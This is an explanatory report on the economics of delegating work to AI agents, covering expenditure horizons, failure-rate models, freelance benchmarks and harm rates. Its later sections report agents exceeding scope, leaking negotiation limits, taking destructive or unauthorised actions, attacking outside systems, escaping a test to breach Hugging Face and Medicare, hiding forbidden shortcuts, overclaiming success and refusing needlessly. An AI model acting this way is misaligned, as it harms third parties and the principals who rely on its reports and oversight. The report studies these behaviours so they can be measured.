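In a 2026 note, METR reviews the measures that testers can read off such curves. Five of those measures give the following results for the made-up agent.

| Measure | Result in the example | When it breaks down |
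|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | 8% for $400 | When more money keeps improving the score, so that the ranking of agents depends on the budget |
| Time horizon | 16 hours, the time the programmer needs to match what the agent does for $400 | When no person's work is good enough to compare |
| Expenditure horizon | $1,600, where the curves cross | When the agent wins at every budget, or the curves are so close in slope that a small error moves the crossing a long way |
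| Cost saving | $400, because the agent does for $400 what the programmer does for $800 | When each extra dollar always buys more from the agent, so the saving has no limit |
| Relative cost at a fixed score | The programmer costs twice as much for an 8% cut | When the agent can't reach the score at any price |

METR's published time horizons, usually given for a 50% success rate, use a cruder version of the second measure, because they count only whether the agent reaches each task's pass mark. If the pass mark for the website were a 10% cut, which takes the programmer 20 hours, the agent with $400 would fail, and it would get the same score for cutting 8% as for cutting nothing.

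A principal can do better by stopping the agent before it reaches the expenditure horizon. At $1,600, the shop gets the same cut from either worker, so using the agent saves nothing. The shop does best by stopping the agent at $400, when another $100 would buy less than a further 1%, and paying the programmer for the rest. This assumes that the programmer can still find improvements at the same rate after the agent has made the easy ones.

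Running the agent a second time wouldn't double the gain. METR's explanation is that an agent may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second run has fewer left to find.

Now suppose a better agent cuts the loading time by 2% for every $100. The curves never cross, so there is no finite expenditure horizon. The relative cost is still defined, and is 2 for every score. For the first agent, the relative cost varies from 4 for a 4% cut to 1 for a 16% cut, so it has to be published with the score. METR recommends no single measure, but notes that relative cost remains useful when an agent beats people at every budget.

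### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

METR applied the expenditure horizon to a real problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in *Expenditure Horizon* (Cunningham, Shetty and colleagues, July 2026). The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics processors (GPUs). Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two.

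To draw the human curve, METR interviewed two leading contributors. They had spent about 142 hours on six improvements that together saved 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours spent on each record from its code and discussion. For the six improvements, the model's total was well below the contributors' total, so METR multiplied the model's estimates by 1.58. That gave about 16 hours for each 1%, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour and which METR rounded to $2,500.

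The true cost may be much higher. METR left out the time contributors spent thinking and chatting about ideas, which one of them estimated at about 500 hours. Spread over his 18 records, that would add about 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the six improvements took on average. METR also left out computing costs, but these were only $3,000 to $4,000 per contributor across all their records.

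METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each over five days, starting from the March 2026 record. The agents could test ideas on 32 GPUs at once. All six appeared to make progress. Because training times vary slightly from run to run, an agent that keeps its best result will sometimes keep a lucky one, so METR ran each claimed improvement at least 40 more times. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in these reruns, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

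Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5% and a horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300. At METR's estimated rate, a person with $10,000 would have gained 4%. The contest's maintainer judged some of the agents' changes too fragile to accept, such as one that froze part of the network just before it reached the target. Only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes he would accept, and the published horizons are not adjusted for this.

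METR thinks its harness wasted money. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, because the agents had all the GPUs available throughout. A cheaper harness would probably change the horizons little, since the agents' curves soon become nearly flat. If an agent's gain levels off at 1%, its horizon is $2,500 whether it spends $200 or $2,000 to get there, but spending $200 instead of $2,000 raises the cost saving from $500 to $2,300.

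The horizons depend much more on the estimate of the human cost.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR argues that the comparison between models is more robust than the dollar amounts, although even the models' order changes in the top row. The study also covers only agents working alone on one problem, and a person using an agent might do better than either one alone.

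### Why long tasks can need many attempts

On a task that an agent simply passes or fails, spending more often means trying again. The cost then depends on how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Toby Ord (2025), a researcher at Oxford, proposed a model of this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*

Ord assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, with the minutes measured by how long a person would take. This would happen if a task were a chain of steps and one failed step ruined the whole. If *T* is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

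2^(−*t*/*T*).

The horizon therefore works like a half-life. An agent that succeeds at half of all one-day tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-day tasks, because it would have a 50% chance of getting through each day.

Let an attempt cost *c* for each hour that a person would need, and let the person earn *w* an hour. Dividing the cost of an attempt by the chance of success gives

agent's cost per success = *ct* · 2^(*t*/*T*), and person's cost = *wt*.

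The person's cost rises in proportion to the length of the task, while the agent's rises exponentially. Suppose the shop's clerk earns $30 an hour, and an agent with a two-hour horizon costs $3.75 for each hour of the clerk's work it attempts.

| Clerk's time for the task | Agent's chance of success | Agent's cost per success | Clerk's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | $15 | $60 |
| 4 hours | 25% | $60 | $120 |
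| 6 hours | 12.5% | $180 | $180 |
| 8 hours | 6.25% | $480 | $240 |

The agent is cheaper than a person only on tasks shorter than six hours. At six hours, its chance of success falls to one in eight, which is the ratio of its hourly cost to a person's. Halving the agent's price would raise this limit to eight hours, while doubling its horizon would raise it to 12, so greater reliability would help this agent more than a lower price.

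The table leaves out the cost of checking whether the agent succeeded. If someone has to check each attempt at a cost of $10, the limit falls from six hours to about 4.7 hours. The agent also becomes too expensive for tasks that take the clerk less than about half an hour, because the check costs nearly as much as having the clerk do the task.

Splitting a long task can lower its expected cost. If the shop can divide a six-hour task into three two-hour parts and check each one separately, the expected cost drops from $180 to $45, or to $105 including the checks at $10 each. This works only if the parts are independent and no mistake passes unnoticed from one to the next.

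### Is the failure rate constant?

Under Ord's model, an agent's 80% time horizon should be about a third (0.32) of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. But METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports 80% horizons that are only a sixth to a quarter of the 50% horizons, so success tends to fall faster at first than a constant failure rate implies.

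Later analyses found that success also falls more slowly on long tasks than the model predicts. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Ord has since concluded that agents' failure rate probably isn't constant, and that it falls as a task goes on.

Zhao argues that the curves can't support this conclusion either, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half its tasks and four hours on the rest, and its failure rate never changes during a task. It would succeed at 28% of four-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, doubling their length would square the success rate, reducing it to 8%. Instead, the agent would succeed at 13% of eight-hour tasks, because nearly all the successes come from the easier ones. Someone looking at the combined curve could think that the agent gets more reliable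 as it works.

Repeating each task helps show whether the agent's failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task, since the agent has to get through two hours without failing either way. If the rate falls during a task, the two short successes are less likely, because each run goes through the risky early part. If the rate rises, they are more likely. Zhao shows that the comparison remains valid when some tasks are harder than others, provided the mix of difficulty is the same at every length.

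When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. For the five frontier models in the first version of METR's test set, the results suggested a rising rate. In the newer version, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times. The first result could also mean that human time is a poor guide to difficulty. If an agent always succeeds at some two-hour tasks and always fails at others, succeeding twice is barely harder than succeeding once. Zhao's method also treats a long task as a continuation of a short one. METR's data can't confirm this because no task appears at two lengths.

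*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied the length of its tasks over 10,664 runs. Success fell roughly geometrically as tasks got longer, as a constant failure rate predicts. How fast it fell depended almost as much on the kind of task as on the model, so an agent has different half-lives for different kinds of work. Success fell fastest on a cipher task, in which one wrong early edit invalidates every later step.

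The shop can estimate its costs without settling the question. If it lets the agent try once and gives failures to the clerk, it only needs the observed success rate at each task length. Leaving aside the cost of checking, trying the agent in the example is worthwhile if that rate is above one in eight. If success fell more slowly than in Ord's model, following 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^0.7), the longest task worth trying would be 9.6 hours instead of six.

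### Does each attempt also get more expensive?

The calculation so far assumes that an agent's running cost per human hour is the same for long and short tasks. In December 2025 Ord argued that this hourly cost might be rising. METR's time horizons measure a model's best performance with little regard to cost, so some of the progress they record could come from spending more on each task. If costs grow faster than horizons, new agents will be able to do longer tasks, but only at an impractical price.

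Ord used a METR chart of time horizon against running cost. For each model, he divided the cost of an attempt by the hours a person would need for the task. At the agents' cheapest points, this hourly cost ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. The agents cost far more near the limits of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while o3 reached $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half.

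The models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, but Ord calls this moderate evidence. The chart covered few models, and METR appears to have estimated some of OpenAI's prices. Some of the curves also jumped at the end because the models did not give their answers until the last moment. Ord read his figures from the curves because METR often keeps a model running long after it has stopped improving, which would have made its total spending misleading.

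Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied on its blog that a longer task takes more computing, just as it takes a person more hours. An agent that costs $2 on a one-hour task and $16 on an eight-hour task is no more expensive, relative to a person, on the longer task. The agent becomes less economical only if its cost rises as a share of the human cost, and Redwood put that share at roughly 3% at an agent's 50% horizon.

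That figure conflicts with Ord's data less than it seems. At their cheapest points, the agents in his data cost between 0.3% and 33% of the engineer's wage. The two sides disagree mainly about how close to its limit a principal has to push a model.

Neither running cost is the full cost of delegating. Ord's hourly figures are for attempts, so at a 50% success rate each success costs twice as much. If Redwood's 3% is also the price of an attempt, a success costs 6% of the human price. Checking comes on top. In GDPval, OpenAI's test on professional work, expert review cost 24% of what the work itself cost. With that share, one attempt at the 50% horizon followed by review and a person redoing the failures costs

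3% + 24% + 50% = 77%

of the human price. A free agent would bring this down only to 74%. With an attempt at $120 an hour, as Ord estimated for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, the total would be 174%. So running cost decides the matter if Ord's higher figures are right, but hardly affects it if Redwood's are.

High prices may also be temporary. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that Ord looked only at models that were the best available at release. Cheaper models later reach the same level, and Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The cost of reaching about 27% on a set of hard mathematics problems fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of just over fivefold a year. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks, so prices for real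 work may be falling more slowly. A principal that always wants the newest capability will keep paying the high initial price.

A contributor to *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* questions whether a task that takes twice as long is worth only twice as much. If longer tasks are worth more than that, using an agent could still pay off even if its cost rises steeply with task length. But a task's value doesn't justify paying an agent more than the ordinary wage a person would charge for it, unless the agent is faster or no suitable person is available.

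### Whole projects from freelance sites

METR's tasks are mostly software work that a program can score. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, instead tested agents on complete freelance projects, including architecture, video, audio and product design. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from 358 freelancers. On average, the projects took the professionals 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, though half cost $200 or less.

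Three human evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's on each project and vote on whether the agent passes. It passes if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The comparison is somewhat hard on the agents because the researchers kept only projects with complete, professional-quality human work, which some freelancers fail to deliver.

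The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results from July 2026.

| Model | Projects passed | Spending limit per project | Cost per success if every attempt reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $949 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $600 |
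| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $800 |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports a 16.1% completion rate for Fable 5, based on 218 of the projects. The best models have since reached about 20%, according to IT Brew.

The last column is an upper limit, since the Center for AI Safety chose budgets that most attempts would not use up. If the projects that Fable 5 passes are of average value, it pays for itself only when an attempt costs less than about $100, not counting the cost of checking the work. If those projects are instead worth the median price of $200, an attempt would have to cost less than $32.

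Scale Labs also publishes a cost-saving figure that counts a failed project as a saving of zero, which leaves out the money spent on the failed attempt. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 per project, and an agent costs $50 per project and passes 15.8% of them. The published method would give an average saving of 12%. But a client who hired a freelancer to redo the failed projects would pay an average of $218 per project, 9% more than without the agent.

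Checking the agent's work would add to the cost, because it still requires people. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened and inspected the files as a client would. After the researchers adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may help a principal choose between agents, but not decide whether to accept a particular piece of work.

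The decay model fails on these projects. The agents did no worse on those that had taken people longer, and perhaps slightly better. Current models can finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. Success may still fall as tasks get longer within one kind of work, but a client with several kinds of jobs can't assume that the short ones are the best to give an agent.

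Newer models still do not perform as well as people. Epoch AI tests them on its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the grading criteria on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the successors to both, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

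## How are harmful and self-defeating methods detected and counted?

The comparisons between AI agents and people mostly leave out the cost of harm, which can outweigh all the others. Suppose a task is worth $50, an agent succeeds 90% of the time, and each attempt costs $8 to run and check. The principal gains an average of 0.9 × 50 − 8 = $37 per attempt. Now add a 0.5% chance that an attempt does $10,000 of damage, perhaps by deleting customer records. The expected harm is $50 per attempt, so the principal loses an average of $13. The principal breaks even at a harm rate of 37 ÷ 10,000, or 0.37%, about one attempt in 270.

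An ordinary test would probably miss a problem this rare. An agent with a harm rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of causing no damage in 100 attempts. The principal would need to run about 810 attempts, costing about $6,500, to reduce that chance to 5% for an agent at the break-even rate. Testers therefore also look for conduct that tends to lead to damage, whether or not any damage follows.

### Four kinds of costly method

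The table gives one case of each kind. The wasteful agent comes from BankerToolBench, an investment-banking test. The side effect and the out-of-scope action come from simulated coding work described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on that model. The negotiation case comes from *Faithful Delegates* (Liu, 2026).

| Kind | Case | Final result | Log | State of the environment |
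|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste | An agent makes more than 130 tool calls in 50 minutes, many of them repeated searches | Late and expensive, but possibly correct | The same calls again and again | Usually no trace |
| Side effect | An agent sets up an hourly helper to fix failing code checks and gives it far more permissions than it needs | A helper that does its job | A change to the permission settings | The extra permissions remain |
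| Action outside scope | An agent investigating duplicate notifications takes a service's secret key and reads messages with it | Possibly a correct diagnosis | The agent finding and using the key | Possibly no trace, because reading changes nothing |
| Self-defeating method | A negotiating agent tells the other side the least its client would accept | A deal | The sentence that gave the limit away | A price no better than that limit |

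The final result looks acceptable in every row, as it did for the agents that booked the right flight with the wrong credit card.

The kinds can overlap. An agent that deletes files outside its own folder, for example, has both left its scope and caused a side effect. None of the kinds is the same as damage, so conduct and loss are worth recording separately. The agent with the secret key may have done no damage, while a refund agent can do a lot of damage within its scope by sending permitted amounts to the wrong people.

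### Comparing the outcome with doing nothing

A method is self-defeating if the principal would have been better off had the agent done nothing. Comparing the environment before and after the attempt can attribute to the agent changes that it didn't cause. For example, while a refund agent works, customers send new complaints and the payment company deducts its fees.

Testers can run the agent in one of two identical copies of a simulation and leave the other copy alone for the same length of time. Any difference between the copies is then due to the agent. A real shop has only one set of customers, but it could give the agent a random half of the backlog and compare complaints and losses in the two halves.

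Doing nothing is a low standard, since an agent that paid one valid claim and ignored the rest might pass. It also causes harm, because customers who are owed money keep waiting. The comparison requires the shop to notice and put a value on each difference, and nobody can list in advance everything an agent might damage.

### Measuring lost options

Researchers at DeepMind proposed a way round that difficulty, which is to penalise an agent for closing off future possibilities. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, consider every state the environment could be in. They ask how much harder each one is to reach from the agent's current state than from a baseline state, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. If *R*(*x*; *s*) is the reachability of state *s* from state *x*, and there are *N* states, the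 penalty is

*d* = (1/*N*) Σ max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(current; *s*), 0).

The agent's reward at each step is the task reward minus a penalty, *β* · *d*, where *β* sets the penalty's weight. In the simplest version, *R* is 1 if the agent can ever reach the state and 0 if it can't.

Take a robot that has to cross a room of six squares, with a vase in the way.

| Start | Vase | Goal |
|---|---|---|
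| empty | empty | empty |

A state here is the robot's position and the vase's condition. While the vase is whole, the robot can be in any of five squares, because it can't enter the vase's square without breaking it. Once the vase is broken, the robot can be in any of six. That makes 11 states, and at the start the robot can reach them all.

If the robot goes straight through the vase, it can never get back to the five states with a whole vase, so *d* = 5/11, or 0.45. Going round takes four moves instead of two but makes no state unreachable. If each move carries a penalty of 0.1, the total penalty is 0.2 + 0.45*β* for the direct route and 0.4 for the detour. The robot goes round when *β* is greater than 0.44.

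An earlier measure penalized the agent only if it could no longer return to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so after the first accident the agent has no reason to be careful. Relative reachability distinguishes these cases by counting the states that become unreachable. In a room of two rows of four squares, with two vases side by side between start and goal, breaking one vase makes 13 of 28 states unreachable, and breaking both makes 20 unreachable.

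Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace states with goals. They give the agent a set of extra goals and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them. If *Qᵢ* is the best the agent could still do at extra goal *i*, an action's reward becomes

task reward − *λ* · Σ|*Qᵢ*(action) − *Qᵢ*(nothing)| ÷ Σ *Qᵢ*(nothing).

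Suppose there are three extra goals with values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 if the robot does nothing, and only the 0.9 goal requires a whole vase. Breaking the vase changes the values by 0.9 out of a total of 2.0, a ratio of 0.45. Multiplying this by *λ*, which is 0.67 in most of the experiments, gives a penalty of 0.30.

The extra goals don't have to resemble what the principal cares about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five were enough to make an agent avoid a side effect that nobody had described to it. They argue that this works because damage that hinders many goals will probably hinder the principal's real goal too.

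### Objections to these measures

The agent's behavior depends on the baseline used to measure its side effects. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it did not cause. In a simulated sushi restaurant built by Krakovna and colleagues, such an agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it, because eating is irreversible. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may undo what it was rewarded for achieving. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off the end of a belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had not acted.

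Both research teams prefer to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. This avoids the two problems but can miss delayed damage. If an agent puts a vase on a moving belt, nothing breaks at first. When the vase later breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that moment, so the comparison doesn't count the damage. The remedy is to simulate what happens after each action, which requires a good model of the environment. Without such a model, Turner and colleagues' agent failed a test in which it should have left its own off-switch alone.

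The penalty's weight must also be chosen carefully. In the same experiments, an agent with *λ* above 1 never reached its goal. Finishing the task ended the run, which removed every other option, and the penalty for that was larger than the reward.

Counting options can also miss what matters to people. For example, overwriting a temporary file closes off some states, while reading someone's private messages may close off none. All these experiments also took place in tiny grids. Krakovna and colleagues call theirs simplistic and don't claim to have solved the problem.

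Later work keeps this idea but implements it differently. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies it to agents that gain control over their surroundings. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows any scoring function in place of the *Q* values, adjusts the penalty's weight while the agent works, and gives a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. The usefulness of that guarantee depends on how well the scoring function identifies violations. Most tests of current agents use a simpler method, in which a program or a language model searches the logs for forbidden actions.

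### What one sentence can cost in a negotiation

Liu's benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, measures the cost of one such action. It has 1,764 scenarios in which an agent negotiates for a person over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. The agent knows the person's limit (the worst terms the agent may accept), the range of offers that require permission, and some private facts. A fixed program decides the other side's concessions, so every agent faces the same opponent. If an agent states the limit, the opponent offers exactly that and makes no further concessions.

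The benchmark scores a deal by its surplus,

(*v* − *r*) ÷ (*v*\* − *r*),

where *v* is the value of the deal, *r* is the limit and *v*\* is the best a faithful agent could get. If a customer will take no less than $100 and could get as much as $200, a refund of $170 has a surplus of 0.7. That was also the average for a simple rule-following agent Liu wrote as a reference. When Liu added one sentence to its messages that stated the limit, the surplus fell to zero.

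An agent that settles at its principal's limit has obeyed its instructions, but the principal is no better off than with no deal and still has to pay for the agent. In one test, a billing department offered a $140 credit. The agent replied that its client wanted $165 but would accept as little as $145, and it got $145.

Liu tested 17 open-weight models. The models stated the limit in 2 to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model, but agreed to terms beyond it in only 1 to 26%. A test that only counted deals would have counted all 13,755 they made as successes, though 48% involved at least one breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality.

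The fall to zero is a worst case, because language models often fail to exploit an opponent's known limit. When Liu inserted the disclosing sentence into two models' messages, their surplus fell by about 0.3, or about $30 in the refund example. This figure covers only negotiations that ended in a deal with or without the sentence and where the model had otherwise kept the secret. Liu didn't test the leading commercial models and turned off or limited reasoning in the models that had it. The program that searches for disclosures also misses paraphrases, so the true rates of disclosure could be higher.

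### Destructive and over-eager actions

OpenAI's system card gives rates for stronger models. One set of tests places the models in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, but every task can be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which lists the actions that need the user's approval.

| Share of tests with the outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
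|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke misbehavior. To estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary work, it took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past use, had each model write the next turn, and used a language model to simulate the tools' outputs. A monitor flagged conduct that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 34 tasks for Astra (0.063%) and 73 for Sol (0.135%). Milder faults, such as overclaiming success, were more common, at 13.6% for Astra and 19.5% for Sol.

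Astra's two overall rates, 3.0% with the policy and 0.063% in ordinary coding, differ almost 50-fold. An agent that earns $37 per attempt before harm would break even at the lower rate if the average incident cost about $59,000, and at the higher rate if it cost about $1,200. A shop that took its harm rate from a published test without asking how the testers chose the tasks could overestimate or underestimate its own rate.

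The comparison between the models is also less certain than the counts suggest. The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. Astra's reasoning also mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded such tasks for both models, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, rejects any broad claim about alignment that rests on tests of mundane use.

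### Attacks on targets outside the test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got a less favourable result for Astra with a different test. It gave models difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Language models simulated everything the agent could reach, so no real system was at risk. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block attacks.

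Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model completed an attack on outside software. GPT-5.5 never did, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 6.3% of the time, and Astra did so 29.2% of the time. These rates cover only completed attacks, so part of the gap may reflect Astra's greater skill.

The models came out in the opposite order in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI placed a tempting but forbidden target beside very hard hacking problems, and Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of runs while Astra never did. Because the two tests disagree about which model is safer, neither result supports a general ranking.

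Clearer instructions greatly reduced attacks. In AISI's early results, which OpenAI published on 3 September, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the task didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the task ruled the internet out more explicitly. At $10,000 of harm per attack, a rate of 0.4% would still be slightly above the break-even point in the earlier example. With only two cases, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.4%.

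Astra often recognised that it was in a simulation, and it may have attacked only because it thought nothing was real. AISI considers it possible that the model would do the same elsewhere, and real events involving other models give some support to that concern. In July, AISI ran a cybersecurity task 122 times with live internet access and found 19 out-of-scope actions in ten of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. Out-of-scope actions occurred in 8% of runs, but dividing actions by runs would give 16%, so anyone publishing a rate has to say whether it counts runs or actions.

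The instructions may have been partly at fault here too. According to OpenAI, the task listed which networks were in scope and named some that weren't, but it didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet. AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause.

An agent's own account of its work is a poor way to detect harmful or self-defeating methods. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models used forbidden shortcuts in 7.8 to 14.1% of AISI's cybersecurity runs. The models didn't reliably admit to the shortcuts when AISI asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention them.

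### Two incidents outside the laboratory

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own and had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test.

The attack defeated the purpose of the task OpenAI had delegated. OpenAI had set the agents difficult hacking problems to find out how capable they were, and breaking into another company couldn't show that. The attack also harmed a company that had no part in the test, and OpenAI had to investigate the breach and impose strict controls on later training and testing. The victim, not OpenAI, first made the breach public. A test score would not have reflected any of these consequences.

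In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Help Net Security reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. It didn't need to break in to read the public files, and it had no right to read the others. Whoever received the agent's answer might have taken it for thorough research. Reading a file doesn't change it, so the evidence of an intrusion like this is in the access records of the organisation that was broken into.

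At the same rate of out-of-scope action, an agent that succeeds more often at what it attempts would also do more damage. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Astra's successor broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168.

### The cost of too much caution

A principal could avoid most of these harms by using an agent that refuses anything doubtful, but would then lose the value of the work. In one of OpenAI's tests, the agent should respect a warning, but Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. An agent that always gave up at the first obstacle would get a perfect score on this test.

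Suppose a more cautious version of the agent in the $50 example lowers the harm rate from 0.5% to 0.1%, but refuses 20% of ordinary tasks after spending $2 on each. The tasks it accepts earn an average of $27 each after subtracting harm, so it averages 0.8 × 27 − 0.2 × 2 = $21.20 per task, while the original agent loses $13. If the original agent's harm rate were only 0.05%, it would earn $32 per task. A cautious version that cut that rate to 0.01%, with the same refusal rate and the same spending per refusal, would earn only $28.40.

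Liu found that instructions designed to keep agents loyal made one model, Qwen3.5-9B, too cautious. It committed fewer breaches, but the share of its negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%, and the share with the right outcome and no breach fell by 7 percentage points. Another safeguard used code to block unauthorised agreements. It stopped nearly all of them, but it didn't read the messages, so it couldn't stop the agent from giving away secrets.

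Asking for confirmation is a milder form of caution, and its value depends on the agent. Suppose OpenAI's confirmation policy leads to one question per task, and answering it costs $1 of someone's time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy prevented 10.8 unintended outcomes per 100 tasks, which would cost about $9 per outcome prevented. For Astra, it prevented only 0.4, which would cost $250 each. On ordinary work, where both models cause fewer unintended outcomes, preventing each one would cost even more.

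A question is also wasted if nobody considers it before replying. In AISI's simulations, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, while the two older models never asked. Astra received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

Developers publish some figures on needless refusals. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors while handling harmful ones more safely. Those tests concern sensitive topics in conversation, so a shop can learn little from them about whether an agent will keep interrupting its staff over routine refunds. The shop can measure this by including plain, permitted requests in its own test and counting every refusal, unanswered case and unnecessary question as a cost. It can estimate the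 cost of these faults more easily than the cost of errors, because it knows what a clerk's time costs.

### Should harm have a price or a prohibition?

Krakovna and colleagues compare prohibitions with penalties. A prohibition works well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid, but it is too rigid as a general rule. An agent forbidden to do anything irreversible can't make an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. An agent that is penalized instead will break the eggs because the meal is worth the penalty, but it won't break a vase just to take a shortcut.

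Pricing harm has the same weakness as pricing errors, since a large enough gain can justify any amount of it. If the task in the example were worth $500 instead of $50, the break-even harm rate would rise from 0.37% to 4.4%, although each incident would be just as bad. The principal might accept that when its own money is at risk, but it has no right to do so when the loss falls on a customer or on a company like Hugging Face, which gains nothing from the task and never agreed to the risk. Pricing harm also requires an estimate of the harm rate, and the rates from 2026 vary too much between tests to provide an estimate for rare disasters.

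The refund shop can put a price on waste, delay and small mistakes it can correct, and weigh that price against the value of the work. It should prohibit serious or hard-to-reverse actions that it can name in advance, such as opening unrelated accounts or sending customers' data outside the company. Some of these are illegal anyway. Astra still attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs after AISI had clarified the scope, so the shop should enforce these prohibitions with technical limits as well as instructions. For example, an agent without access to the customer database can't delete it, so the shop doesn't need to know how often it would try.

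## When is the cost acceptable, and who decides?

A shop that has blocked the worst actions still has to choose between agents that differ in price, success rate and remaining risk. Two people looking at the same measurements can choose different agents if they use different rules.

### Three rules that pick different agents

Suppose the shop wants an agent to settle claims from trade customers. A correct settlement is worth $50. Occasionally an agent sends one customer's records to another, which does $10,000 of damage. The cost per claim in the table covers running, checking and rework.

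| Agent | Success rate | Cost per claim | Harmful events | Expected harm per claim | Net value per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 96% | $8 | 0.15% | $15 | $25 |
| E | 80% | $3 | 0.20% | $20 | $17 |
| F | 80% | $14 | 0.05% | $5 | $21 |

One rule is to choose the agent with the highest expected net value. That is agent D, at 0.96 × $50 − $8 − 0.0015 × $10,000 = $25.

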